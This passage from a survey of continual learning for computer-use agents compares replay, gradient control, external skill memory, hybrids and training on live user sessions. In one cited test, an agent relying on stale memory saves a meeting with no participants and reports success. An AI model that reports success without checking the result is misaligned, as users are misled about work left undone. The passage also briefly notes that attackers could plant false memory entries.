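Xue and colleagues suggest that the damage may have been limited because training changed only about 20% of the parameters by more than 0.00001. Their learning rate was a tenth of that threshold, and common training algorithms move a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each update. A parameter would need about ten updates in the same direction to cross the threshold, so the low learning rate may explain much of the sparsity. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that the sparsity of updates did not consistently predict forgetting.

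### Replay and gradient control on whole tasks

The oldest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes some earlier tasks into the new training. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. A third option is to keep the main model's weights unchanged and train a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each program, with a router that picks the right one.

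Shang and colleagues compared all three with their own method, which controls the gradient. After the agent learns each program, their system marks the 2% of neurons in certain layers that were most active. If a marked neuron is inactive while the agent learns the next program, the system treats it as holding knowledge specific to older software and blocks any change to it. If the neuron is active, the system treats it as part of a skill the programs share, and removes only the part of its update that lies along the directions in which earlier training moved it. Unmarked neurons train normally. The method needs no old traces and adds about 1% to the training time.

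The team trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GRPO on OSWorld tasks. After the model had learned the VLC media player, Thunderbird and Writer, its success rates were as follows.

| Method | VLC | Thunderbird | Writer | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RL | 29.4% | 33.3% | 47.6% | 37.7% |
| Separate LoRA adapters | 34.0% | 46.7% | 42.9% | 41.4% |
| Replay | 35.3% | 51.1% | 46.0% | 44.0% |
| EWC | 28.3% | 51.1% | 52.4% | 44.8% |
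| Gradient control | 35.3% | 57.8% | 57.1% | 50.3% |

The three programs have only about 50 test tasks in total, so the lead over replay and EWC comes to about three tasks. The lead also depends on what share of the neurons the system marks. With 1% or 3% marked instead of 2%, the overall score was 40.9% or 44.2%, no better than replay.

Over a longer sequence of eight programs, gradient control finished at 42.7% and plain RL at 37.3%. Retained performance averaged 93.1% across the stages with gradient control and 86.8% without it, although plain RL retained slightly more at the last stage. The agent with gradient control also scored 9.1 points higher on each newly learned program, so better learning accounts for much of its lead.

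ACuRL, which also trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GRPO, reported no catastrophic forgetting, although its losses were similar to those of this plain RL baseline. Retained performance for ACuRL's UI-TARS agent after its three programs works out at about 85%, close to the baseline's average.

### CGL and tests on recorded phone traces

CGL, the method from Yao and colleagues, combines RL with imitation. The agent samples several answers for each step, and if none of them earns the full reward, it also trains on the recorded demonstration. Imitation has the most weight early in each new group of apps and less as the agent becomes more certain. When the imitation gradient conflicts with the RL gradient, the system removes the conflicting part of the imitation gradient. There was no old data for calculating the old apps' gradients, so the method relies on RL updates being less likely to damage old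 skills.

Yao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven groups of phone apps, one group after another. They scored the agent on how often it predicted the right action at a step in a recorded trace, not on whether it could complete tasks on a running phone.

| Training | Steps predicted correctly | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.9% | −5.7 points |
| SFT with 5% replay | 79.8% | −3.1 points |
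| SFT with a KL penalty | 80.8% | −1.0 point |
| GRPO | 81.5% | −0.6 points |
| CGL | 82.3% | 0.0 points |
| SFT on all seven groups at once | 83.5% | not applicable |

Penalising distance from the earlier model prevented most of the forgetting caused by SFT, and worked better than replaying a small sample of old data. CGL had a small advantage over ordinary GRPO in all three task orders tested. Small errors per step still add up over a task, so CGL predicted every step correctly in only 38.0% of the traces, compared with 36.8% for GRPO and 23.5% for SFT.

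### GUI-AiF and GUI-AC on locating screen elements

Two other methods address only the skill of finding the right element on a screenshot. *Continual GUI Agents* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GUI-AiF, which gives the model a bonus when its guesses for the same instruction differ in position and region. This is meant to keep the model from settling on the layouts and button sizes in its current training data. All the guesses get the same bonus, even the wrong ones, so the method also needs a KL penalty to stop the model from drifting. Without that penalty, its final score on the ScreenSpot-V2 test fell from 83.5% to 79.6%.

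GUI-AC changes the training rule instead. It penalises wrong guesses more heavily if the model had given them a high probability, because these are often habits from an earlier interface. Correct guesses that had a low probability are valuable, but GRPO's clipping limits how much the model can learn from them in one update. GUI-AC raises that limit from 1.2 to 1.65 times the old probability when only one of four guesses is right.

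| Training | ScreenSpot-V2, after mobile, desktop and web | ScreenSpot-Pro, after normal and high resolution |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-G², an earlier RL method | 80.3% | 16.7% |
| GUI-AiF | 83.5% | 19.0% |
| GUI-AC | 85.1% | 23.1% |

GUI-AC kept its lead over GUI-AiF across three training runs and when Lin and colleagues reversed the order of the platforms. But the two papers describe different training data for the desktop and web stages, which may account for part of that lead.

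These experiments are more informative about adaptation than about forgetting, because training on later platforms improved performance on earlier ones. Backward transfer on ScreenSpot-V2 was 1.4 points for one method and 1.5 for the other. Finding elements is also only a small part of the problem, since misplaced clicks caused 11.9% of the failures that Xue and colleagues found in their best agent.

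### Whether RL forgets less than SFT

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method and compared those that did equally well on a new task. On mathematics, science questions, tool use and a simulated robot task, the RL models kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, and the SFT models lost much more. Forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from the original, measured on the new task:

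$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input from the new task, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and $\pi$ is the trained one. A developer can calculate the expression without any old data. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small experiment with images.

In that experiment, a network had to label each even digit with any even digit and each odd digit with any odd one, so many sets of answers were equally correct. SFT trained the network towards one arbitrary set, which could be far from its original outputs. RL rewarded any correct answer, so the network could keep the ones it already tended to give. When the researchers worked out the correct answers closest to the network's original outputs and used those for SFT, the network forgot even less than with RL.

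A computer task can have many correct solutions. If an agent usually saves files with a keyboard shortcut, training on a teacher's traces that always use the menu will push it away from a habit that worked, whereas training on its own successful traces won't. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes RL's advantage in limiting forgetting mainly to on-policy data, and suggests that samples taken at the start of each pass through the data may be recent enough. SFT on filtered traces from the agent's latest round of practice is close to this, so it should cause less forgetting than SFT on demonstrations. However, these experiments used language and robot tasks, not computer use.

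The teacher also seems to affect what a model forgets. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Gemma model that imitated a Qwen teacher forgot more broadly than a Qwen model that imitated the same teacher. The Qwen student even beat the RL models on one test of science questions outside its training. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), text-based agents that learned to predict the results of their actions forgot less with RL than with SFT on nearly all benchmarks.

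*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) presents the most direct challenge. The researchers repeated experiments in which SFT had caused severe forgetting, but used lower learning rates and smaller batches. On a tool-use task, these changes lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points and preserved 9.27 points on older abilities. In another experiment, SFT matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting. SFT also learned two tasks in sequence about as well as an on-policy method designed to prevent forgetting. The on-policy method was less sensitive to its settings, but it could also cause severe forgetting if the researchers chose those settings only for performance on the new task.

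This result weakens some of the evidence from computer-use agents. Yao and colleagues ran SFT at ten times the learning rate they used for GRPO, so part of the 5.7-point loss in their table may come from the higher rate. Shenfeld and colleagues' finding is harder to dismiss on these grounds because they varied the settings of both methods.

Both results could be correct if forgetting depends on how far training moves the model from its original state, since a low learning rate and on-policy data can each keep that distance small. However, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that this distance, measured by KL divergence, did not fully predict forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter model. RL preserved more of the model's internal circuits (groups of components that work together), but the model learned the new task more slowly.

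On-policy RL isn't always enough to prevent forgetting, either. In the robot experiments in *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), avoiding catastrophic forgetting required a large pretrained model, LoRA adapters and on-policy RL, and removing any one of them brought the forgetting back. Models are usually trained with SFT and then RL, but according to *TSRL* (2026), RL may not fully recover what the model forgot during SFT.

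### Losing the ability to learn

An agent could keep its old skills and still become worse at learning new ones, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes tests on models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, trained on text in a series of languages. After enough training, the models did worse on a separate Vietnamese learning task. The decline began later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. The decline also occurred when the mixture of languages stayed the same throughout training, so changing tasks are not the only cause.

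Resetting the weights restores plasticity but erases knowledge. In the language-model experiments of *FIRE* (2026), a fully reset model did no better than one with plasticity loss, while a partial reset balanced plasticity and knowledge better. Qwen-CUA's developers restart each round from the same checkpoint, which prevents updates from building up in the weights over many rounds.

ACuRL's five-program sequence offers a rough check on whether a computer-use agent keeps its ability to learn new software. After Impress, training on each new program raised the agent's score by 3.3, 3.8, 2.0 and 3.2 points in turn. The gains show no clear decline, but each amounts to about four test tasks or fewer, and the programs differ in difficulty. A better test would give an experienced agent and a fresh copy of its original model the same practice in a new program, then compare how quickly they improve.

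### From a few programs to a lifetime

Researchers have started to build benchmarks that present tasks as a stream. These benchmarks differ in the length of the stream and in how much of the agent's work they test.

| Stream | Longest sequence | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot, as used for GUI-AiF and GUI-AC | 3 platforms or 2 resolutions | Locating one element on a screenshot |
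| AndroidControl-CL, from Yao and colleagues | 7 groups of phone apps | Predicting each action in a recorded trace |
| ACuRL's sequences | 5 desktop programs | Completing whole tasks |
| OSWorld, as divided by Shang and colleagues | 8 desktop programs | Completing whole tasks |

AndroidControl-CL, the largest of these benchmarks, contains about 6,000 traces from 89 apps, grouped by purpose, such as shopping, communication or travel. The agent trains on one group at a time without access to earlier data, and after each group it is tested on traces from every group so far. Yao and colleagues provide three training orders because the order can affect the result. In Shang and colleagues' experiments with plain RL, the VLC score fell from 37.3% to 29.4% when the agent trained next on Thunderbird and Writer, but rose to 41.2% when it trained next on VS Code and GIMP. The two final scores differ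 by only about two test tasks, so a benchmark would need many more tasks per program to measure such effects reliably.

These streams are also more orderly than real use. They mark where one program ends and the next begins, and each program or group appears for training only once. A user switches between programs all day and may return to one after it has been updated. Liu and colleagues list app updates, dark mode and language changes among the shifts they have not yet studied.

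Six programs and three rounds of training are enough to show that an agent can adapt without an immediate collapse, but not to show what would happen over years, because small losses compound. If each new program removed 1% of an agent's remaining skill in an old one, the agent would have 95% of that skill after five programs but 22% after 150, or about three years at one a week. A test with 107 tasks can't detect a 1% loss. ACuRL's results are therefore compatible with severe forgetting in the long run, and also with steady improvement, since later practice sometimes raised the scores on earlier programs.

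## Storing experience in memory or in the weights

Developers can avoid this kind of forgetting by leaving the weights unchanged and giving the agent an external memory, where it saves text or small programs to read in later tasks. Researchers often call a reusable entry a "skill", and use "harness" for all the software around the model, including its prompts, tools and memory.

### From a trace to a stored lesson

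Suppose an update to an invoicing program moves the Export command from the File menu to the Share menu. An agent that has to save an invoice as a PDF opens File, looks through two more menus, and finds the command on its ninth step. The trace shows where Export is now, but it also includes a lot of searching and the details of that invoice. A model therefore summarises it, typically in one of these forms.

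| Form | What goes into memory |
|---|---|
| Workflow | To save a {document} as a PDF, open Share, choose Export, then choose PDF |
| Warning | The File menu no longer contains Export, so don't search there |
| Program | A script that opens Share, selects Export and fills in the dialog |

The lesson helps only if the agent finds it again. EvoSkill-GUI, a system from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect, Revise, Reuse*, compares the words in a new request with a short description of each skill. The basic score is

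$$0.6\,\frac{|O|}{|Q|} + 0.4\,\frac{|O|}{|Q \cup T|}$$

where $Q$ is the set of words in the request, $T$ is the set in the description, and $O$ is the set they share. The system adds points if the application or keywords match, and subtracts points if the skill lacks an important concept from the request. It reuses the best skill if the final score is above 0.6, and otherwise writes a new one.

For the request "export March invoice PDF", a skill described as "export invoice PDF" gets a basic score of 0.75, but one described as "export document PDF" gets only 0.46, although the steps are the same. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases but also bring in skills that don't fit. On MobileWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, lowering the threshold to 0.4 cut an agent's success rate from 69.5% to 55.2%, and raising it to 0.8 cut the rate to 66.7%.

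The system can also revise its memory after each task. In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (Hu, Liang and Zhu, 2026), a model decides whether to create, edit or delete a skill, or leave the library unchanged. Some systems only add entries. If an application update later moves Export to a toolbar, their memory may contain both the old and new locations, and the agent may retrieve the old one.

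### When a lesson goes stale

Following the outdated lesson, the agent opens the Share menu, finds no Export command, and wastes a few steps before looking elsewhere. It would be worse if Export stayed in the Share menu but now emailed the invoice to the client instead of saving it, because the agent could then complete the old steps without any visible sign of a mistake.

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested hidden changes of this kind with agents that send commands to a service rather than operate a screen. In one test, an agent scheduled a meeting and listed the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renamed the field "guests". The agent's next request came with a tool description that showed the new name, but the agent used the old one. The service ignored the unknown field and saved a meeting with no participants, and the agent reported success.

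In one set of tests, the documentation gave the range of a setting but not its meaning, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. Across six models, agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time. Valid experience raised this to 100%, and outdated experience lowered it to 23%. Experienced agents had mostly stopped checking. When only the documentation listed the correct fields, agents without experience looked them up in every run, while agents with experience did so in at most 6%.

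The agents' success rate was 20 to 30 points lower when their memory files, retrieved notes or saved scripts were outdated than when they were valid. The gap was 53 points when the earlier task was still in the conversation. Success with outdated experience fell further with more practice, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

Telling the agents about the update raised their success rate only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation, placed next to the request, raised it to 99%, but such an instruction did almost nothing when the documentation lacked the answer. The most dependable remedy was to make the agent read back what it had saved. In the invoice example, the agent would open the folder and confirm that the PDF is there. Reading back raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

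An agent that works through the screen is more likely to notice a change, since a missing menu item is hard to overlook. But *DeltaReplay* (2026) notes that maps of phone apps also need repair or fresh exploration after a major redesign.

### Workflows and strategies for web agents

An early example of this approach is *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024). A GPT-4 agent worked through the WebArena tasks one site at a time. After each task, a model judged whether the attempt had succeeded, and the system turned successful attempts into workflows, replacing details such as "dry cat food" with a placeholder for any product name. Later workflows could build on earlier ones. For example, the steps for finding a place on a map became the start of a workflow for finding its zip code.

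The agent completed 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that didn't use human-written workflows. The earlier agent also read the pages' HTML, and a version limited to the same input as the new agent scored only 15.0%. However, many WebArena tasks are variations on one template, so a workflow from one may almost solve the next. On a subset with one task per template, Wang, Mao and colleagues report 33.2% with workflows and 20.5% for the limited version of the earlier agent. The workflows therefore also helped with less similar tasks, but the gain was smaller.

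*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores general strategies instead of routines, and draws them from failures as well as successes. In the invoice example, a strategy might be to use the program's search box when a familiar command is missing. That would still help after the next redesign. The paper compares both kinds of memory on WebArena, excluding its map tasks.

| Model | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
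|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

ReasoningBank gains 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 points over using no memory, each more than two standard errors by the rule of thumb used for UI-TARS. The workflows helped much less than they had helped GPT-4, perhaps because the newer models had already learned many of the routines.

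On the shopping tasks, learning from failures raised ReasoningBank's score from 46.5% to 49.7%. Adding failures to Agent Workflow Memory, which had no method for learning from them, lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%. ReasoningBank's judge was right only 72.7% of the time, but results changed little when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%. A bad note may do less harm than a bad training example because the agent can ignore the note.

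### Skill libraries for desktop and phone agents

The web agents in these experiments read pages as structured text. Hu, Liang and Zhu instead tested a skill library on an agent that uses screenshots and mouse clicks, in four OSWorld applications. They kept the agent, EvoCUA-32B, fixed and had another model, Kimi K2.5, write its skills. The agent repeated the same tasks for 20 to 40 rounds, with no skills in the first five. A second agent did the same with an empty library throughout.

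| Application | Test tasks | Lead in the first five rounds | Lead once skills were available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP | 26 | −4.0 points | 5.7 points |
| VLC | 17 | 4.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Writer | 23 | 9.1 points | 11.8 points |
| Thunderbird | 15 | −6.7 points | 12.4 points |

The two agents had the same setup in the first five rounds, so their early differences are noise. Allowing for those differences, the lead grew by 2.7 points on Writer and by 9.7 to 19.1 points on the other three applications. The researchers ran each condition once per application, so the exact size of these gains is uncertain. The model that wrote the skills also saw the official scores for these same tasks. The results are therefore evidence that an agent can get better at tasks it repeats, but they don't measure how it would do on new ones.

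In GIMP, 43.3% of the skills the agent retrieved came from a different task, but Hu, Liang and Zhu couldn't tell how much those skills helped. One skill for making a background transparent was edited repeatedly, yet the agent completed the task it came from in only 2 of 35 rounds. Better instructions may not help much if an agent can't carry them out accurately.

EvoSkill-GUI divides each skill into separate files, including a plan, alternative ways to find a screen element, and rules for recovering from errors. After a failure, the same model reviews the trace in a separate session without seeing the skill or the agent's reasoning. The agent then edits the file that seems to be at fault. For example, if the Export command had moved, the agent could add the new location as an alternative and keep the rest of the skill. On phone tasks, this process fixed 16 of 23 failures caused by a bad plan,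 6 of 12 caused by misidentified screen elements, and 1 of 4 caused by an unexpected situation.

On OSWorld, EvoSkill-GUI raised one 8-billion-parameter agent from 46.7% to 54.8% and another from 23.8% to 34.3%. But after a failure, the agents could revise their skills and try again up to twice. An agent whose results vary between attempts will complete more tasks if it gets more attempts. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) calls retrying "a strong confound" and uses a control that retries with its memory unchanged.

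Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison on MobileWorld. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 53.3% in one attempt, 62.8% with three independent attempts and 69.5% with revised skills. The last two used about the same number of tokens, so more than half of the 16.2-point gain could come from retrying. The remaining 6.7 points amount to about seven tasks, or roughly 1.5 standard errors.

### PILOT's changes during a run

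Most of these systems record a lesson after the task ends, too late to help with that task. PILOT, introduced by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *PILOT in the Loop*, uses two copies of the same model: a worker that carries out the task and a supervisor that monitors the worker and can redirect or stop it. The supervisor can also add to the stored skills and memory during the run, and any worker that starts afterwards can use the additions.

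In one coding task, a worker split a calculation across several processors and added the same correction term on each, so the total included it several times. The supervisor spotted the error and told the worker to add the term once, after combining the results. The final program passed all its tests.

To measure learning across tasks, the team ran PILOT repeatedly on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, keeping the models' weights fixed. The skills were written without the verifier, but after each sweep the team kept only updates from runs that had passed it. The best pass rate rose from 66.3% to 80.9% with GLM-5.1 and from 68.5% to 80.9% with Kimi-K2.6. On average, the agents wrote 42.9% and 47.4% less text per task, respectively.

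These gains compare the first sweep with the best of 21, which favours PILOT. If an agent learned nothing and its scores varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, its best sweep would be about 3.8 points above its average. PILOT had scored 71.9% and 71.3% in a separate test without accumulated experience, and measured from those scores, the gains are 9.0 and 9.6 points. Luck is unlikely to explain all of PILOT's gains, because two other harnesses, Pi and OpenCode, gained only 2.3 and 7.9 points with GLM-5.1 on the same measure.

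PILOT's three benchmarks consist of terminal and software-engineering tasks that make little or no use of a graphical interface. A supervisor for a screen-based agent would also have to recognise a wrong click or a misread dialog, which these benchmarks don't test.

### Memory and weight updates compared

| | External memory | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A lesson can take effect seconds after one attempt | Hours or days, usually after many attempts |
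| Cost | More text to read in every task that uses it | Expensive training, but no extra reading afterwards |
| Capacity | Limited by retrieval and the size of the model's input | Much larger, but new training can damage old skills |
| Reversibility | Delete or restore a single entry | Return to an earlier model and lose everything since |
| Privacy | Easy to separate by user, inspect and delete | Hard to find or remove one user's information |
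| Transfer to new tasks | Facts and procedures, if the agent retrieves them | Can also improve perception and the accuracy of actions |

Writing to memory takes little compute, but repeatedly reading from it adds up. If an agent includes a 1,000-token skill in its input at each of 50 steps, it processes 50,000 extra tokens per task, although systems that reuse earlier computation need less compute for repeated text. A good skill can make up for this by shortening the task, as PILOT's results suggest. According to *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), stores like ReasoningBank grow quickly and add many tokens, while a workflow library grows only when the agent meets new kinds of work.

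More entries don't always help. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes a digital avatar agent whose developers kept the model fixed and revised its skills, prompts and tools in four rounds. Accuracy rose from 82.40 to 92.55 over the first two rounds. Adding rules for rare cases then made the agent less accurate, less effective or both, so the developers went back to the second version.

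Going back was easy because the changes were outside the model. Hu, Liang and Zhu likewise record every change to a skill in a version history, so a developer can see which task led to a bad edit. In an ordinary weight update, thousands of traces affect the same parameters, so there is no single entry to delete. A separate LoRA adapter is a partial exception because a developer can remove it as a whole.

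The privacy advantage depends on how the developer uses the memory. Notes about one user's invoices can stay on that user's machine. But anyone with access can read a client's name in a plain-text note, and a shared library would expose it to other users. False entries are also a security risk if an attacker can plant them.

### MetaClaw and other hybrids

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines written skills with slower training. When an agent fails, a model analyses the trace and writes a new skill, which the agent can use at once. The system also collects later traces and uses them to train a LoRA adapter with RL on a cloud service. It trains when the user is likely to be away, based on set sleeping hours, 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or a meeting in the user's calendar.

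The system discards traces from before a new skill took effect. Suppose the agent fails to find Export and then gets a note about the Share menu. Training on the old failure would penalise the model for a problem that the note has already solved.

The team tested MetaClaw on simulated office work at the command line. The first part covered 30 workdays, and the second covered 14 days of tasks that mainly required following rules, such as using the right date format.

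| Agent | Accuracy, part 1 | Files fully correct, part 1 | Accuracy, part 2 | Files fully correct, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 alone | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| With skills | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| With skills and weight updates | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

Skills alone improved rule-following in the second part but didn't increase the number of fully correct files in the first. In one task, the agent had to add an entry with four fields to a log. With a skill, it got the time format right but still left out one field. It got all four right only after the weight updates. Xia and colleagues conclude that weight updates were necessary for completing such tasks reliably. But they didn't test weight updates without skills, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes to the full system.

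*SE-GA* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that use graphical interfaces. The agent retrieves successful traces from similar tasks while it works, and a separate training stage trains this experience into its weights. A hybrid like this could use a note about the Share menu immediately and train on it only if the note stays correct long enough. After the next redesign, the agent would have to unlearn the habit, which is harder than deleting a note.

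### Whether agents need to learn in their weights after release

Researchers disagree about whether memory is enough. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) that agents should learn mainly from their own interactions. They envisage agents that adapt over long periods of continuous experience and learn from rewards in their environment instead of relying on human judgement. In "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner" (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a huge problem. He compared using written notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written instructions.

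In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that broad training and learning within a long context might be enough for much of what people want from these systems, although he also expected progress on continual learning. On this view, an agent can read what it needs to know for a job, keep notes between sessions, and switch to a better model every few months.

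A model can improve with use even if its weights are fixed, as ReasoningBank, PILOT and the skill libraries all showed by raising the scores of fixed models. But evidence suggests that some skills are hard to pass on in writing. In the first part of MetaClaw's evaluation, the agent needed weight updates to complete more tasks, and repeated edits to the GIMP skill didn't fix the transparency task. These failures don't establish a permanent limit, because a more capable model may get more out of the same notes.

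Silver and Sutton's proposal also depends on useful rewards. Some tasks provide them, such as programming tasks with tests, but most everyday computer tasks have no verifier. Without a reliable reward, weight updates could reinforce the agent's mistakes.

Long context is a weaker substitute for learning than its size suggests. If each of the 318 tool calls in an average OSWorld 2.0 task added 1,500 tokens, a context of a million tokens would hold about two tasks. An agent that works for months has to summarise its experience, and may leave out a detail that matters later. Even when the experience is in context, the agent may not use it well. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, outdated experience did the most harm when it was still in the conversation.

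The argument for waiting for a new general model instead of training further is strongest for widely used software. On OSWorld-Verified, the later general model Qwen3.8-27B matched the specialised CUA-Master, so a user who had waited would have got much the same improvement without further training. On WeaveBench, CUA-Master was still far ahead. New general models are also unlikely to learn a company's private software or its rules for naming invoices, because their developers never see either. An agent can probably learn the naming rules from a note, but operating an unfamiliar private program accurately may take practice and weight updates.

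## Learning from real users' sessions

A company's private program rarely comes with a resettable copy and a set of verifiers. An agent could learn to use such a program only while doing work for employees, and real use lacks nearly everything the training methods described so far rely on.

| | Practice in a sandbox | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | Often 8 or more, all from the same state | One |
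| After a mistake | The developer resets the machine | Somebody has to repair the damage, if that is possible |
| Evidence of success | A verifier or a judge | Whatever the user does next, which may be nothing |
| The goal | Fixed in the instruction | The user may change it halfway through |
| Trying an unusual action | Costs computing time | May send an email or spend money |
| Source of the tasks | The developer chooses them | Whoever uses the agent and allows training |

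Having only one attempt at each task is a basic obstacle for RL. GRPO scores each attempt relative to others at the same task, so the advantage of a single attempt is always zero. A developer can use the reward itself instead, such as +1 for a satisfied user and −1 for a dissatisfied one, but this ignores the agent's usual performance. If an agent satisfies users 80% of the time, GRPO with many attempts would give a success an advantage of +0.5 and a failure −2, so each failure would count four times as much as a success. With raw rewards, both count the same, so most of each update reinforces ordinary behaviour, and the developer needs more data to find out which actions made the difference.

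RL also depends on the model trying actions it wouldn't usually take. In a sandbox, an agent can click an unfamiliar button to find out what it does, but on a user's computer that click may send an unfinished message to a client.

Training on physical test phones is a step between the sandbox and real use. *ClawGUI* supports this through the same interface it uses for emulated phones. On an emulator, the system can check a result by inspecting the app's records. It can't do this on a physical phone, so a model has to judge the final screen. People also have to write the tasks by hand to ensure the agent can do them and the judge can check them. The 17.1% success rate mentioned earlier came from training in 64 virtual environments. The paper gives no score for an agent trained on physical phones, so the benefit is unmeasured.

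### How OpenClaw-RL uses the next message

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on a user's own computer. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train the model behind it while people use it. The method treats whatever follows an agent's action, called the next state, as evidence about that action. The next state can be the user's reply, the output of a command or a changed screen.

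1. The assistant sends its requests to a server that runs the model. The server groups them by session and excludes background work, such as organising the assistant's memory, from training.
2. The next request in a session contains the next state for the previous response.
3. A separate judge reads the response and the next state. It gives a score of 1 if the task moved forward, −1 if something was wrong, and 0 if the evidence is unclear.
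4. The judge also decides whether the next state contains a useful correction. If it does, the judge writes short hints, and the system picks one.
5. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and has a copy of the same model recalculate the probabilities of the words in the original response. The copy with the hint acts as the teacher.
6. After 16 samples, the system updates the model using both the scores and the teacher's probabilities. The server goes on answering requests in the meantime and switches to the new weights when they are ready.

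Suppose a user asks for the total of a budget, and the agent gives a figure from an earlier conversation without opening the spreadsheet. The user replies, "You should have checked the file first." The judge scores the answer −1. Training on that score makes the answer less likely but doesn't show the agent what to do instead, so the judge also writes a hint, such as "Open the file before answering questions about its contents." With this hint in the prompt, the agent would probably have opened the file. Training makes it more likely to do so without the hint.

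The system applies this at every position in the response, to the few tokens (words or parts of words) that the model considered most likely there. For a token $v$, the training signal is

$$A_v = w_v \times \text{clip}\left(\log\frac{\pi(v \mid s, h)}{\pi(v \mid s)},\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

where $s$ is the prompt and the response so far, $h$ is the hint, and $w_v$ is the token's share of the probability among these candidates without the hint. A positive signal makes the token more likely. The table uses invented numbers and treats each possible first move as a single token.

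| First move | Probability without the hint | Probability with the hint | Log ratio | After clipping | Weight | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1.95 | −1 | 0.875 | −0.875 |
| Open the file | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.79 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Clipping keeps an extreme hint from dominating the update. The better action was already unlikely, so the weights make most of the signal discourage what the model was about to do.

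The teacher recalculates probabilities only along the response the agent gave. In this example, the model therefore learns that it should have opened the file, but not what to do once it is open.

Timing is a bigger problem for long computer tasks because the system links each correction to the response just before it. An agent may open the wrong file at step 3 and not receive the complaint until step 40. Wang, Chen and colleagues instruct the judge to score a tool call as good if it returns a result without an error. Opening the wrong file would therefore probably score +1, and the complaint would count against the final response.

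### Results with simulated users

In the main experiment, a language model, Qwen3-32B, played three users working on school maths problems, and no real people took part. A student wanted answers that didn't look AI-written, without bold text or numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted comments with warm phrases such as "well done!"

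The agent was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each session opened with a fixed message that didn't mention the preference. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first reply to meet the preference three times in a row. They compared their method with two external-memory systems, Mem0 and Cognee.

| Method | Sessions needed, one model shared by all three users | Sessions needed, a separate model for each user |
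|---|---|---|
| Scores and corrections | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Corrections only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Learning from corrections alone was slow, probably because many replies don't contain one. "Thanks, looks good" can be scored but contains no hint. The choice of hint also matters. In a test with a larger model, learning from scores alone took 15.8 sessions. Adding corrections reduced this to 12.5 when the system chose the hint that best preserved the model's likely words, but increased it to 16.1 when the hint was chosen at random.

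With a shared model, agents adapted to users about four sessions sooner through weight updates than with the memory systems. With separate models, the two approaches were practically equal on average but differed for individual users. The student's agent needed 19.2 sessions with weight updates and 13.4 with Mem0, while the teaching assistant's needed 11.8 with weight updates and 14.8 with Cognee. These figures are averages of five trials, and the paper doesn't report how much the trials varied.

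The shared model probably also had more training data. If the session count is per user, as the paper's wording suggests, the model learned from each user's ten sessions plus about twenty from the other two users.

A person could state any of these preferences in one sentence, and a memory system should be able to save it after the first complaint. Mem0 and Cognee may therefore have needed 15 sessions because a small model uses its notes poorly, rather than because of a limit of memory in general. All three preferences also concern style, so an agent can satisfy them without doing better work. For example, after training, one comment on a pupil's homework grew from "Correct answer: 189 hours" to several paragraphs of praise with emoji.

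The paper's screen-based experiment used no feedback from users. The agent trained on OSWorld tasks in the cloud. Its success rate on those tasks was 31% when it learned from the final result alone and 33% when it also learned from a judge's score for each step.

### Evidence from coding tools

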